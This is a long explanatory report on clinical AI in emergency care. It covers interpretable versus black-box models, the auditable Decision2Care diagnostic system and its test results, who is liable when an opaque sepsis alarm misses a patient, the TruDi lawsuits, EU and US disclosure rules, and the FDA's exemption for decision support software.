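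A vendor may have little reason to build a model that can be inspected. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A company would struggle to charge for each use of a model that fits on an index card. A vendor can also sell a simple model but keep its coefficients secret, as Bamboo Health does with its overdose score.

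The case for readable curves is weaker for scans and free text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a curve for each pixel would not help. Rudin argues that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Most AI products for emergency medicine read images, and chatbots work with free text.

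### How Decision2Care records its decisions

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that can use free text and still leave a detailed decision log. It examines an emergency patient's record, requests tests, and suggests a diagnosis and treatment without writing text. Language-model agents can also do these tasks, but they write out their reasoning, and that text may omit the finding that led to a decision.

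The system has two parts. A decision model answers questions with probabilities, and a controller, which is ordinary software, turns the probabilities into actions by fixed rules. The questions are "typed", meaning that each has a set form. Some list options, such as possible next steps in the examination. The model gives each option a probability, and the controller carries out the most probable one. Others need a yes or no, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, and the controller acts if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. The controller then adds the result to the patient's record and queries the model again, until the most probable next step is to make a final diagnosis. A case takes 233 questions on average.

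For each question, the log stores the patient information the system had at that moment, the probabilities, and the rule the controller applied. A reviewer can rerun any question with the same information, or change one finding and see the effect.

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after surgeons removed her gallbladder. From her history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs, which was the correct diagnosis. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. The researchers obtained these figures by asking the model an extra question after each step. A reviewer can use them to see that the model began with a diagnosis the patient could hardly have had, and to identify which scan corrected it.

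Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They compared it with three language models running as agents in MIRA-v2, an existing research system.

| | Decision2Care | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all 546 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Heart attack (13 patients) | 69% | 86% | 83% | 86% |
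| Pneumonia (21 patients) | 46% | 37% | 52% | 53% |
| Median time per patient | 2.2 seconds | 93 seconds | 92 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Cost of all 546 | $1.31 | $20.50 | $69.10 | $79.70 |

Decision2Care got about 28 more of the 546 patients wrong than the best agent did. More than half of that gap came from gallbladder inflammation, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. The questions may not be the cause, because another decision model using the same questions scored ten points higher on that disease.

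The overall figure also depends heavily on the mix of patients. Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation made up half of the admissions, and Decision2Care diagnosed almost every case of appendicitis. Everyone in the test had one of 12 diseases and was ill enough to be admitted, so the test did not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who could safely go home.

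### What the log can reveal

The system takes two seconds per case, so Bao and colleagues could check which findings a diagnosis depended on. They removed one kind of evidence from each finished record and ran the diagnosis again. Lipase and amylase are enzymes that leak into the blood from an inflamed pancreas. Among the 37 patients with pancreatitis who had results for these enzymes, removing the results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, or 20 fewer correct diagnoses. Removing any other kind of evidence did not change accuracy for pancreatitis. Guidelines base the diagnosis on these enzymes, so the system was relying on the right evidence.

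Across all the diseases, removing CT reports lowered performance by 24 points among the patients who had them, while removing the physical examination, vital signs or routine blood tests lowered it by 1.3 points or less. The model may still have used those findings, because removing one finding may change nothing if another points to the same diagnosis.

The system also gives a confidence score for each diagnosis. The researchers set a threshold of 0.70, which 269 cases, about half, reached. Of those diagnoses, 265 were correct. The system would have sent the other 277 cases to a doctor for review. Appendicitis accounted for 130 of the confident diagnoses. Only about a third of the cases involving the other 11 diseases reached the threshold.

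All four confident errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and each time the system's confidence jumped after a single imaging report. In one case, an ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system made that its diagnosis. The patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the system had never ordered tests for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the result for one of these enzymes, lipase, the diagnosis stayed the same, but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a doctor. In two other patients, the system misdiagnosed an inflamed gallbladder, once as gallstones alone and once as a blocked bile duct.

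The fourth error is debatable. The patient had a scan the day after gallbladder surgery, and the system diagnosed the bleeding that the scan showed. The hospital's recorded diagnosis was the inflammation that had led to the operation.

In three of the four cases, including the debatable one, the system gave the recorded diagnosis when the researchers removed the imaging report. This helps explain the errors, but it would not have helped a doctor avoid them, because nobody knew at the time which report was misleading. Ignoring every CT report would have made the system much worse. A hospital could use the finding to change the rules, for example by requiring an enzyme test before the system accepts a gallbladder diagnosis, and then test the new version.

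A log is useful during care only if clinicians can spot errors in it. Bao and colleagues provide some evidence from a separate task, in which Decision2Care predicted whether patients would die. Three intensive care clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed the same 72 cases. They saw which records the system had read, its probabilities and its prediction, but not the patient's outcome. The researchers deliberately included many errors, and 33 of the 72 predictions about death within 90 days were wrong. The clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of their 216 reviews. Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings were for wrong predictions, 65 of the 99 reviews of wrong predictions were favourable.

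The result gives little reason to expect that a doctor who reads the log will catch most errors, although a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the clinicians had also been wrong. Each review took a little over a minute, after the clinician had spent more than three minutes on the case.

### What stays hidden in Decision2Care

The decision model is still a black box. The log shows that a chest scan raised the probability of a clot to 0.96, but not how the model calculated that number. A reviewer gets a few hundred small unexplained outputs instead of the single one a conventional system might provide. This makes it easier to find the step that went wrong, but the reviewer may still not know why it went wrong.

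Repeating a question does not always produce the same answer. The researchers used Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI that can respond slightly differently to identical requests. When they repeated 3,875 treatment questions that Jev had answered with yes, 73 answers changed to no. An investigator who repeats a question months later may also get a newer version of the model. Bao and colleagues got similar accuracy from two models that a hospital can run on its own hardware, where it can keep the old version.

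Decision2Care can also learn the kind of pattern that caused the asthma problem. Patients often die after doctors decide to limit treatment, and Bao and colleagues warn that the system's mortality predictions may partly reflect such decisions. A GAM would show this kind of pattern as a curve, but with Decision2Care a reviewer would have to notice that the prediction changed when the system processed a particular note.

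All the results come from past records, and the tests of diagnosis come from a single hospital. The researchers repeated only the mortality predictions elsewhere, on Stanford patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lungs, and found similar accuracy. They also report that Decision2Care's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the hospital's own first-day care (88% against 81%), but they used a language model to judge this. Nobody has yet shown that doctors make better decisions with the system or that patients benefit.

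### Should medicine accept a black box that works?

Rudin wants developers to use interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions. She accepts that some task might require a black box, but says she has not come across one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision "unless absolutely necessary". It also says that developers should always try to build an equally accurate interpretable model, but that most never try.

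The same paper argues that one missed case or false alarm may be too many when the stakes are high, which is also a reason to care about accuracy. If an opaque sepsis alarm finds five more patients in every hundred than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable alarm so it can understand its software will have an alarm that misses those five patients.

Some medical ethicists reject a general preference for interpretable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help. Convincing explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that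 smaller operations worked as well. In these ethicists' view, a hospital should ask for proof that a system works and use it only for the task the proof covers.

The two sides draw different lessons from the asthma case. The ethicists hold that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been using it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. In his lecture slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the original model correct for an insurer's calculations but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

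But a rule against untested uses would not have identified asthma as the problem. To find the fault in an opaque model, researchers would have had to run a trial that used its predictions to decide whom to admit. The first sign might have been deaths among patients with asthma, which a small trial could have missed. Because the researchers could read their model, they found the fault before any patient was at risk. This is the strongest argument for interpretable models, and it holds even if they predict outcomes in old records no better than black boxes do.

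The comparison with drugs also depends on evidence that most emergency AI lacks. Aspirin has been tested in many randomised trials, while few of the AI systems in emergency departments have been tested in any. In the Copenhagen trial, an accurate model did not significantly help dispatchers to recognise cardiac arrests.

A drug stays the same from one year to the next, but software can change with each update, and a model's performance can also vary between hospitals. Epic's second sepsis model needed a much higher threshold in Cleveland than in Michigan to catch the same share of cases, and the Toronto kidney model failed because a file format changed. A good trial of one version at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about another version elsewhere. The ethicists' argument can still hold for a fixed version that a hospital has tested on its own patients and continues to monitor. It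 fails if the vendor updates the model faster than the hospital can test it, and testing a sepsis alarm can take months.

An interpretable model makes updates easier to handle if the vendor discloses the formula. If the new version of a sepsis score differs only in its curve for lactate, the hospital can see this on the day of the update and begin by testing the patients whose scores have changed. With a black box, it has to look for changes everywhere. The hospital still needs to test an interpretable model, because the formula cannot show whether the hospital's own software records a normal heart rate as 80 or as zero.

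## Who answers for harm when nobody can reconstruct the decision?

If a black-box system rates a patient as low risk and she dies, her family may want an explanation, compensation or both. They need evidence for either, and the system may not have stored it.

### A case review with missing records

In this invented case, a 74-year-old woman arrives at 2 pm with a fever and confusion. Her sepsis score is 11, and the alarm stays silent because the hospital has set it to go off at 25. A nurse sees the low score and sends her to the waiting room. At 5 pm another nurse finds her drowsy, with very low blood pressure. The patient gets antibiotics at 5:20 and dies of sepsis two days later.

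| What a reviewer needs | What it would show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The score at each time | Whether her risk rose while she waited | Every score except the latest |
| The inputs behind each score | Whether the software received her real temperature and breathing rate | The values as the software received them, and when |
| The model version | Whether any published or local test covers the model that scored her | The version number, or the old version itself |
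| The threshold | Whether the alarm should have gone off | The setting in force that afternoon |
| Who saw the score | Whether it could have influenced anyone | What was on the screen when a nurse opened the chart |
| What they did | Whether staff followed or overrode the score | Whether the score played any part in the decision |

Several failures could leave the same record. A nurse may have mistyped the temperature, or the hospital's software may have sent it in the wrong unit. The hospital may have set the threshold too high. The model may perform badly in patients who take beta blockers. The score may have passed 25 at 3 pm and set off an alarm that somebody muted. Each failure points to a different person or company, and a reviewer who has only the last score and the nursing notes cannot tell which one occurred.

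A complete record would answer most of these questions, but it would not show why a fever and confusion produced a score of only 11. Finding that out would take the formula or the vendor's help. The low score may not be a fault, because an alarm that works as well as it did in testing still misses some patients.

### Explaining and paying

Answerability means being able to say what happened and why, while liability means having to pay for the harm. A hospital's insurer can settle the family's claim without anyone learning why the score was low. New Zealand compensates patients for treatment injuries without even asking who was at fault. Such payments help the family, but the next patient with the same symptoms may still get the same low score of 11.

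A doctor who can account for every decision may owe nothing, because careful treatment sometimes fails. A doctor who uses a black-box system may have to pay for a decision that she can only partly explain. The vendor could explain the system's score but has no general duty to explain it to the family. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, fears that clinicians will become a "liability sink" for errors they could not control.

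### The clinician

To win a malpractice claim, the family has to prove that a clinician fell short of what a reasonable colleague would have done, and that this caused the death. Texas and Georgia require proof of more than ordinary negligence for many emergency care claims.

The AI's opacity makes this kind of fault only slightly harder to prove, because the woman's vital signs are on record and an expert witness can say whether a reasonable nurse would have sent her to the waiting room. The low score helps the nurse's defence only if it was reasonable to rely on it, which is hard to argue when nobody at the hospital can say what the score was based on or how often it is wrong for patients like her. Experiments on automation bias suggest that a low score could have swayed the nurse, but they cannot prove that it did.

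Phillips reports Medical Protection's warning that doctors could face claims for overriding a correct output as well as for following a wrong one. The risk of being sued for overriding the system may grow. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include the use of AI, so that not using a tool could itself count as poor practice.

The family may then fail on causation even if the nurse was clearly at fault. Suppose 20% of patients like the woman die when they get antibiotics promptly, and each hour's delay multiplies the risk by 1.07, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues cite. After three hours the risk is

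20% × 1.07³ ≈ 24.5%

The delay accounts for 4.5 of those 24.5 percentage points, so about 18% of the deaths among patients who waited three hours would be due to the wait. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50% that the delay caused the death. An expert could argue that this woman's chances were better than average, and some American states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival. A perfect decision log would not remove this difficulty, because the disease kills some patients even without the delay.

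### The hospital

A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the staff it employs. It can also be directly at fault for how it chooses and supervises its tools. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital whose staff failed to intervene while a young man's broken leg lost circulation inside a cast. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed a hospital's own duties, which include maintaining safe and adequate equipment, overseeing patient care and enforcing adequate policies. Neither case involved AI, but a court could apply the same duties to a sepsis alarm.

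Under *Thompson*, the patient also has to show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem. A hospital with a black-box alarm can truthfully say that it did not know why the alarm missed patients, or even that it missed them. It is harder for the hospital to deny that it should have known, because it could have tested the alarm and counted the missed cases. Published evidence strengthens the patient's claim. After the 2021 Michigan study, a hospital would have struggled to argue that nobody could have known that Epic's first sepsis model might miss most cases.

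The need to prove that a hospital knew about a problem gives hospitals a reason not to test for one. If a hospital tests its alarm and finds that it misses 40% of cases, a patient's lawyer may later use the record of that test against it. Courts could largely remove the advantage of not testing by treating failure to test as a fault in itself, but a hospital's lawyers cannot be sure in advance that they will.

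Claims of discrimination raise a similar problem. A US rule requires "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms. The American Medical Association, which opposed that part of the rule when the government proposed it, says it applies to physicians. A doctor or hospital can compare missed cases between groups of patients, but may not be able to tell whether the model uses race or something closely linked to it.

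### The vendor

Under product liability law, the family has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product can be defective because of its design or because the company failed to warn about a risk. One missed patient does not prove a bad design. The family's expert would have to show that the model performs unacceptably badly for a certain kind of patient and, in many states, that a safer design was feasible. The expert may need the formula, the training data and the developer's tests to show this.

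A failure-to-warn claim can be simpler. If the vendor's tests showed that the alarm often missed patients on beta blockers, and the vendor did not tell hospitals, the family does not have to explain how the alarm computed its result. It would still need the test results, which are in the vendor's files.

The family also has to prove that a working alarm would have changed what the staff did. A vendor could point to the Copenhagen trial, in which dispatchers who saw correct alerts recognised cardiac arrests no sooner than dispatchers who did not see them. If the hospital has kept records of how nurses responded to earlier alerts, both sides have better evidence.

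A vendor's defence depends partly on how its product reached the market, because federal law can bar some claims before anyone examines the software. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have gone through the FDA's full approval process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let claims proceed over a device that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an older one.

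### How patients tried to get the TruDi records

Two lawsuits over a surgical device show how long it can take to reach a vendor's records. The device, Acclarent's TruDi, shows surgeons where their instruments are during nose and sinus operations. Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added AI to help recognise anatomy and suggest a path for the instrument. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery with the system in June 2022 and suffered a stroke after an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain.

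Ralph did not know whether to blame the surgeon, the specialists monitoring her nerves or the device. She asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions and produce documents before she decided whether to sue. Her lawyer wanted to know who at the company had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses". The trial judge granted the request, but the appeals court in Fort Worth reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before her deadline to sue the company.

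Walker (2024), writing for the court in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, concluded that Ralph had not shown why she needed more information before suing. Texas courts allow questioning before a lawsuit only if its likely benefit outweighs the burden, and Ralph had to prove that with facts. Her petition mostly repeated the wording of the rule. Her lawyer had already told the trial judge about surgeons' complaints and a voluntary recall, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the supplier of the AI component.

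The rule protects companies from expensive searches based on a hunch. But it is hard on patients harmed by a black-box system, who may need the vendor's records to find out whom to sue. Ralph had argued that product liability cases are expensive and slow, and that she did not want to bring one without good cause. She later sued Acclarent, as did Donna Fernihough, who had a stroke after surgery with the same system in May 2023. According to Tangermann's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, Fernihough's suit alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. An outsider would have difficulty checking that without the development records.

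On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court, the Fifth, refused Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The court did not find the company at fault or decide that the AI had injured anyone. The inaccurate positions that Ralph alleges could also have come from instrument tracking or the way staff set up the system. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury.

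The September ruling came more than three years after both operations. An emergency department using the same software cannot wait that long to learn about a fault. Even when a demand for documents succeeds, it may not help other hospitals quickly, because courts can restrict who sees a company's secrets.

In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota partly granted a similar request for UnitedHealth's documents on nH Predict, an algorithm that the plaintiffs say the insurer used to stop paying for care after hospital stays. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that this court did not rule on the allegations either.

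### How contracts and the AMA divide the cost

In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards the woman's family $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the hospital. If the hospital has agreed to cover any claim arising from its use of the software, it may have to reimburse the vendor's $600,000 and so bear the full $1 million. Courts do not always enforce such clauses, especially those that cover a company's own negligence.

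The clause can instead require the vendor to cover losses from defects in its software. But if the contract makes the hospital prove the defect, the hospital needs the same evidence that the family lacked. The contract can also cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital still has to pay the remaining $400,000 of the vendor's share, along with its own $400,000.

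Neither kind of clause stops the family from suing the vendor, because the family never signed the contract. But when the hospital covers the vendor's losses, the vendor, which can fix the model, has less financial reason to do so. The hospital has good reason to want the model fixed but may have no way to fix it.

An October 2026 issue brief from the AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control.

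Earlier that month, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the invented case, the vendor would be responsible for the formula, the hospital for the threshold, and the nurse for sending a visibly ill woman to wait. This division is sensible, but it cannot settle the case until someone establishes whether the formula or the threshold failed.

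On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors, rather than physicians, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Institutions that require staff to use a tool could also be liable, according to Vesti.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of American reporting.

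These proposals come from an organisation that represents doctors, and none is law. Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would remove one side of the dilemma that Medical Protection describes. If the protection were too broad, it could also cover a doctor who carelessly dismissed a correct sepsis alert. Shifting liability to the vendor would help a doctor who followed bad advice, but only if someone could prove the product was defective.

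### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, changes who has to prove what for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or the vendor's servers. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

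The directive gives claimants a way to get evidence. Suppose the woman had died in an EU hospital after a new alarm gave her a low score. Her family would first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as her vital signs, the time of the antibiotics and an expert's opinion that an alarm should have caught such a case. The court could then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

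If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the family shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the family establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

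Another presumption covers cases where disclosure does not help enough. Even with the vendor's files, the family may face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link because the system is so complex. If they can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever they cannot prove. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence, so a company with good records has an advantage.

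These rules put a vendor at a disadvantage if it withholds evidence, but it can disclose only what it has. If the hospital overwrote the scores, the family may struggle even to make the claim plausible. The disclosure rules apply between the claimant and the defendant, so a family that sues only the vendor would have to use national law to get the hospital's records. National law also governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission had proposed similar help with evidence for negligence claims involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

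A vendor may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence would be weak for an alarm that misses many older patients, since an ordinary comparison by age could reveal the problem. The directive prohibits contracts that limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but a hospital and a vendor can still agree on how to split the cost between themselves.

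An alarm put on the market before the deadline generally stays under the older rules. A substantial update may bring it under the new ones, because the preamble says a substantially modified product counts as newly marketed when it is changed. Courts will have to decide how large an update must be to count as substantial.

The law in England and Wales is less helpful to the family. Phillips notes that courts there have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although the Act would probably cover AI built into a physical product. For a standalone sepsis alarm, the family would have to prove negligence. Phillips sees an advantage in negligence law because a court can look at each party's conduct rather than place all the blame on the manufacturer. However, the court can do this only if it can find out what each party did.

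### What incident reports can and cannot show

Some harm comes to light through reports to regulators, without a lawsuit. Manufacturers and hospitals in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Prothom Alo's *অস্ত্রোপচারে এআই*, a Bengali version of a Reuters investigation, says the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before Acclarent added AI to it. Since then, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

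Reports rose roughly ninefold, from under three a year to about 25. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI caused the problems. Surgeons may have used the system in many more operations after 2021, and they may have become more willing to report faults. Calculating an injury rate would require the number of operations, which the reports do not contain. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* points out that the FDA's reports are not meant to determine causes.

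Safety reports about medical devices that use AI often have too little detail to show whether the AI was involved in the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 such reports. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and about a third did not contain enough information to tell.

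Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. The Week reports that a study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of FDA authorisation. Early recalls suggest the faults were present when the products went on sale. But a recall count includes only faults that somebody found, and it doesn't measure how many patients those faults harmed.

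A low number of incident reports about emergency AI would be weak evidence that it does little harm. A surgeon whose instrument punctures a patient's skull sees at once that something has gone wrong, but when a sepsis alarm fails to go off, staff see only a patient with sepsis who got worse, as many do. People have to suspect the software before they report it, and a nurse who doesn't know the alarm should have gone off has no reason to suspect it.

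This example uses invented numbers to show how much harm can go unreported. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same alarm and each treats 500 patients with sepsis a year. The alarm misses 40% of these patients, or 20,000 people. If one in 100 of those missed patients dies because there was no alert, 200 people die. If staff suspect the software in one in 20 of these deaths and report half of their suspicions, the regulator receives five reports a year.

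Some software also falls outside the reporting rules because the law does not treat it as a medical device. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network so that health care providers can report AI errors and risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can collect reports from many hospitals, including reports about software that the FDA does not regulate, and may reveal a pattern that no single hospital could see. It still depends on staff recognising an error, and a report without the model version or the inputs may be impossible to compare with others.

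Hospitals may also hold back reports because they fear a patient's lawyer will use them. US law therefore keeps most reports to federally listed patient safety organisations confidential and out of court. This encourages hospitals to be frank, but it also means that other hospitals could learn from a report about the alarm that missed the woman without her family ever seeing it.

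## What must vendors disclose by law?

None of the main American or European rules requires a vendor to give a hospital the formula behind a sepsis alarm. At most, a vendor must disclose the alarm's purpose, the data it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. The United States will require less of this information from 28 December 2026, and the European Union has postponed its more demanding rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

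### The label for predictive tools in American record systems

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets criteria for certifying electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that protects them from payment cuts (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026), so a company that sells these systems to hospitals can hardly ignore the criteria.

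In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required vendors of certified records to describe the predictive tools they supplied. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, the rule's definition of such a tool covers technology that supports decisions with algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data". A weighted sum fitted to old records meets this definition, as does a neural network, so both versions of Epic's sepsis model fall under it.

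The duty began on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). Users of a certified record could then look up 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool the vendor supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule's repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to state whether the tool used characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and how they had checked that it was fair.

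A hospital could use this label to decide which patients to test first. But the label did not include the weights, so the hospital could not find out why the alarm had missed someone. A developer could also state that some information, such as external validation results, was not available. This told the hospital that it had no outside evidence, but the rule did not require the developer to produce any.

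The duty covered predictive tools "supplied as part of certified health IT", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that it did not apply to health care software in general. Epic therefore had to describe its own sepsis alarm, but another company might not have to describe an alarm that a hospital connected to the same record. ONC had considered requiring record systems to show clearly when another company's attributes were missing, but left this out of the final rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*. The rule did not cover a chatbot on a doctor's own phone.

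HTI-1 also required vendors to analyse the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, such as poor validity, unfairness and threats to safety, take steps to reduce them, and publish a summary of how they did so. Legal 500 describes a separate annual review requirement in *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### Why ONC is removing the label

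On 28 October 2026 ONC published another rule, HTI-5, which removes the source attributes and the risk-management duties. It takes effect on 28 December, so the label will have been mandatory for just under two years.

In December 2025, the agency had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), and removed only 14. It kept all the privacy and security criteria it had planned to drop, but did not change its plan for the label.

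ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely used the label, a claim that National Law Review traces to reports from developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal non-discrimination rule. When ONC first proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

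HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but hospitals may see little of this directly. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology rather than directly lower their customers' costs.

It is plausible that few clinicians opened the label, since a doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics has no time to read about a model's training data. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the label wanted to keep it, and that some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A committee might read a label once before choosing an alarm that scores every patient for five years. Counting how often clinicians open the label during care would miss almost all of this use.

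The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500. A standard format lets a hospital compare two alarms item by item. If each vendor chooses what to describe, one may report sensitivity and another only an AUROC, and the hospital cannot tell which alarm would miss fewer patients.

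Certified record systems will still have to support predictive tools, though for a narrower range of data. They must also let users give feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, which follow written rules such as a clinical guideline. That requirement does not cover a sepsis model trained on old records. Vendors may keep publishing their labels, since ONC says that removing a criterion does not require them to remove the feature. After 28 December, however, the certification rules will no longer require a vendor to update the label when it updates the model.

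ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which Legal 500 says HHS could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether that rule would bring back any duty to disclose. Unless a rule does, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in the contract.

### When decision support counts as a medical device

ONC's argument that the FDA looks after safety is only convincing if the FDA reviews these tools. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exemption, which covers only software that meets all four conditions.

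| To be exempt, the software must | Does a typical sepsis alarm meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals or patterns from sensors | Usually, if it uses single values from the record; possibly not, if it analyses a continuous stream from a monitor |
| Display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline | Yes |
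| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Arguably, although the FDA has read this condition narrowly |
| Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it | Doubtful |

Software that reads a head scan or an electrocardiogram fails the first condition, so it normally counts as a device. For a sepsis alarm, the dispute is mostly about the fourth condition. CURB-65, the pneumonia score, easily meets that condition because a doctor can check each point against the patient, which isn't possible with a bare score of 45 out of 100. The FDA recommends that vendors meet the condition by explaining in plain language which patients and inputs the software is for, how its logic works, what data it was developed on and how it performed in validation.

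The exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to disclose. A company that explains its alarm well enough may be able to sell it without FDA review, while one that keeps the alarm's basis secret should have to apply for it. But the exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians can recognise a bad recommendation when they see its basis. In the Michigan experiment with biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps still accepted many wrong diagnoses.

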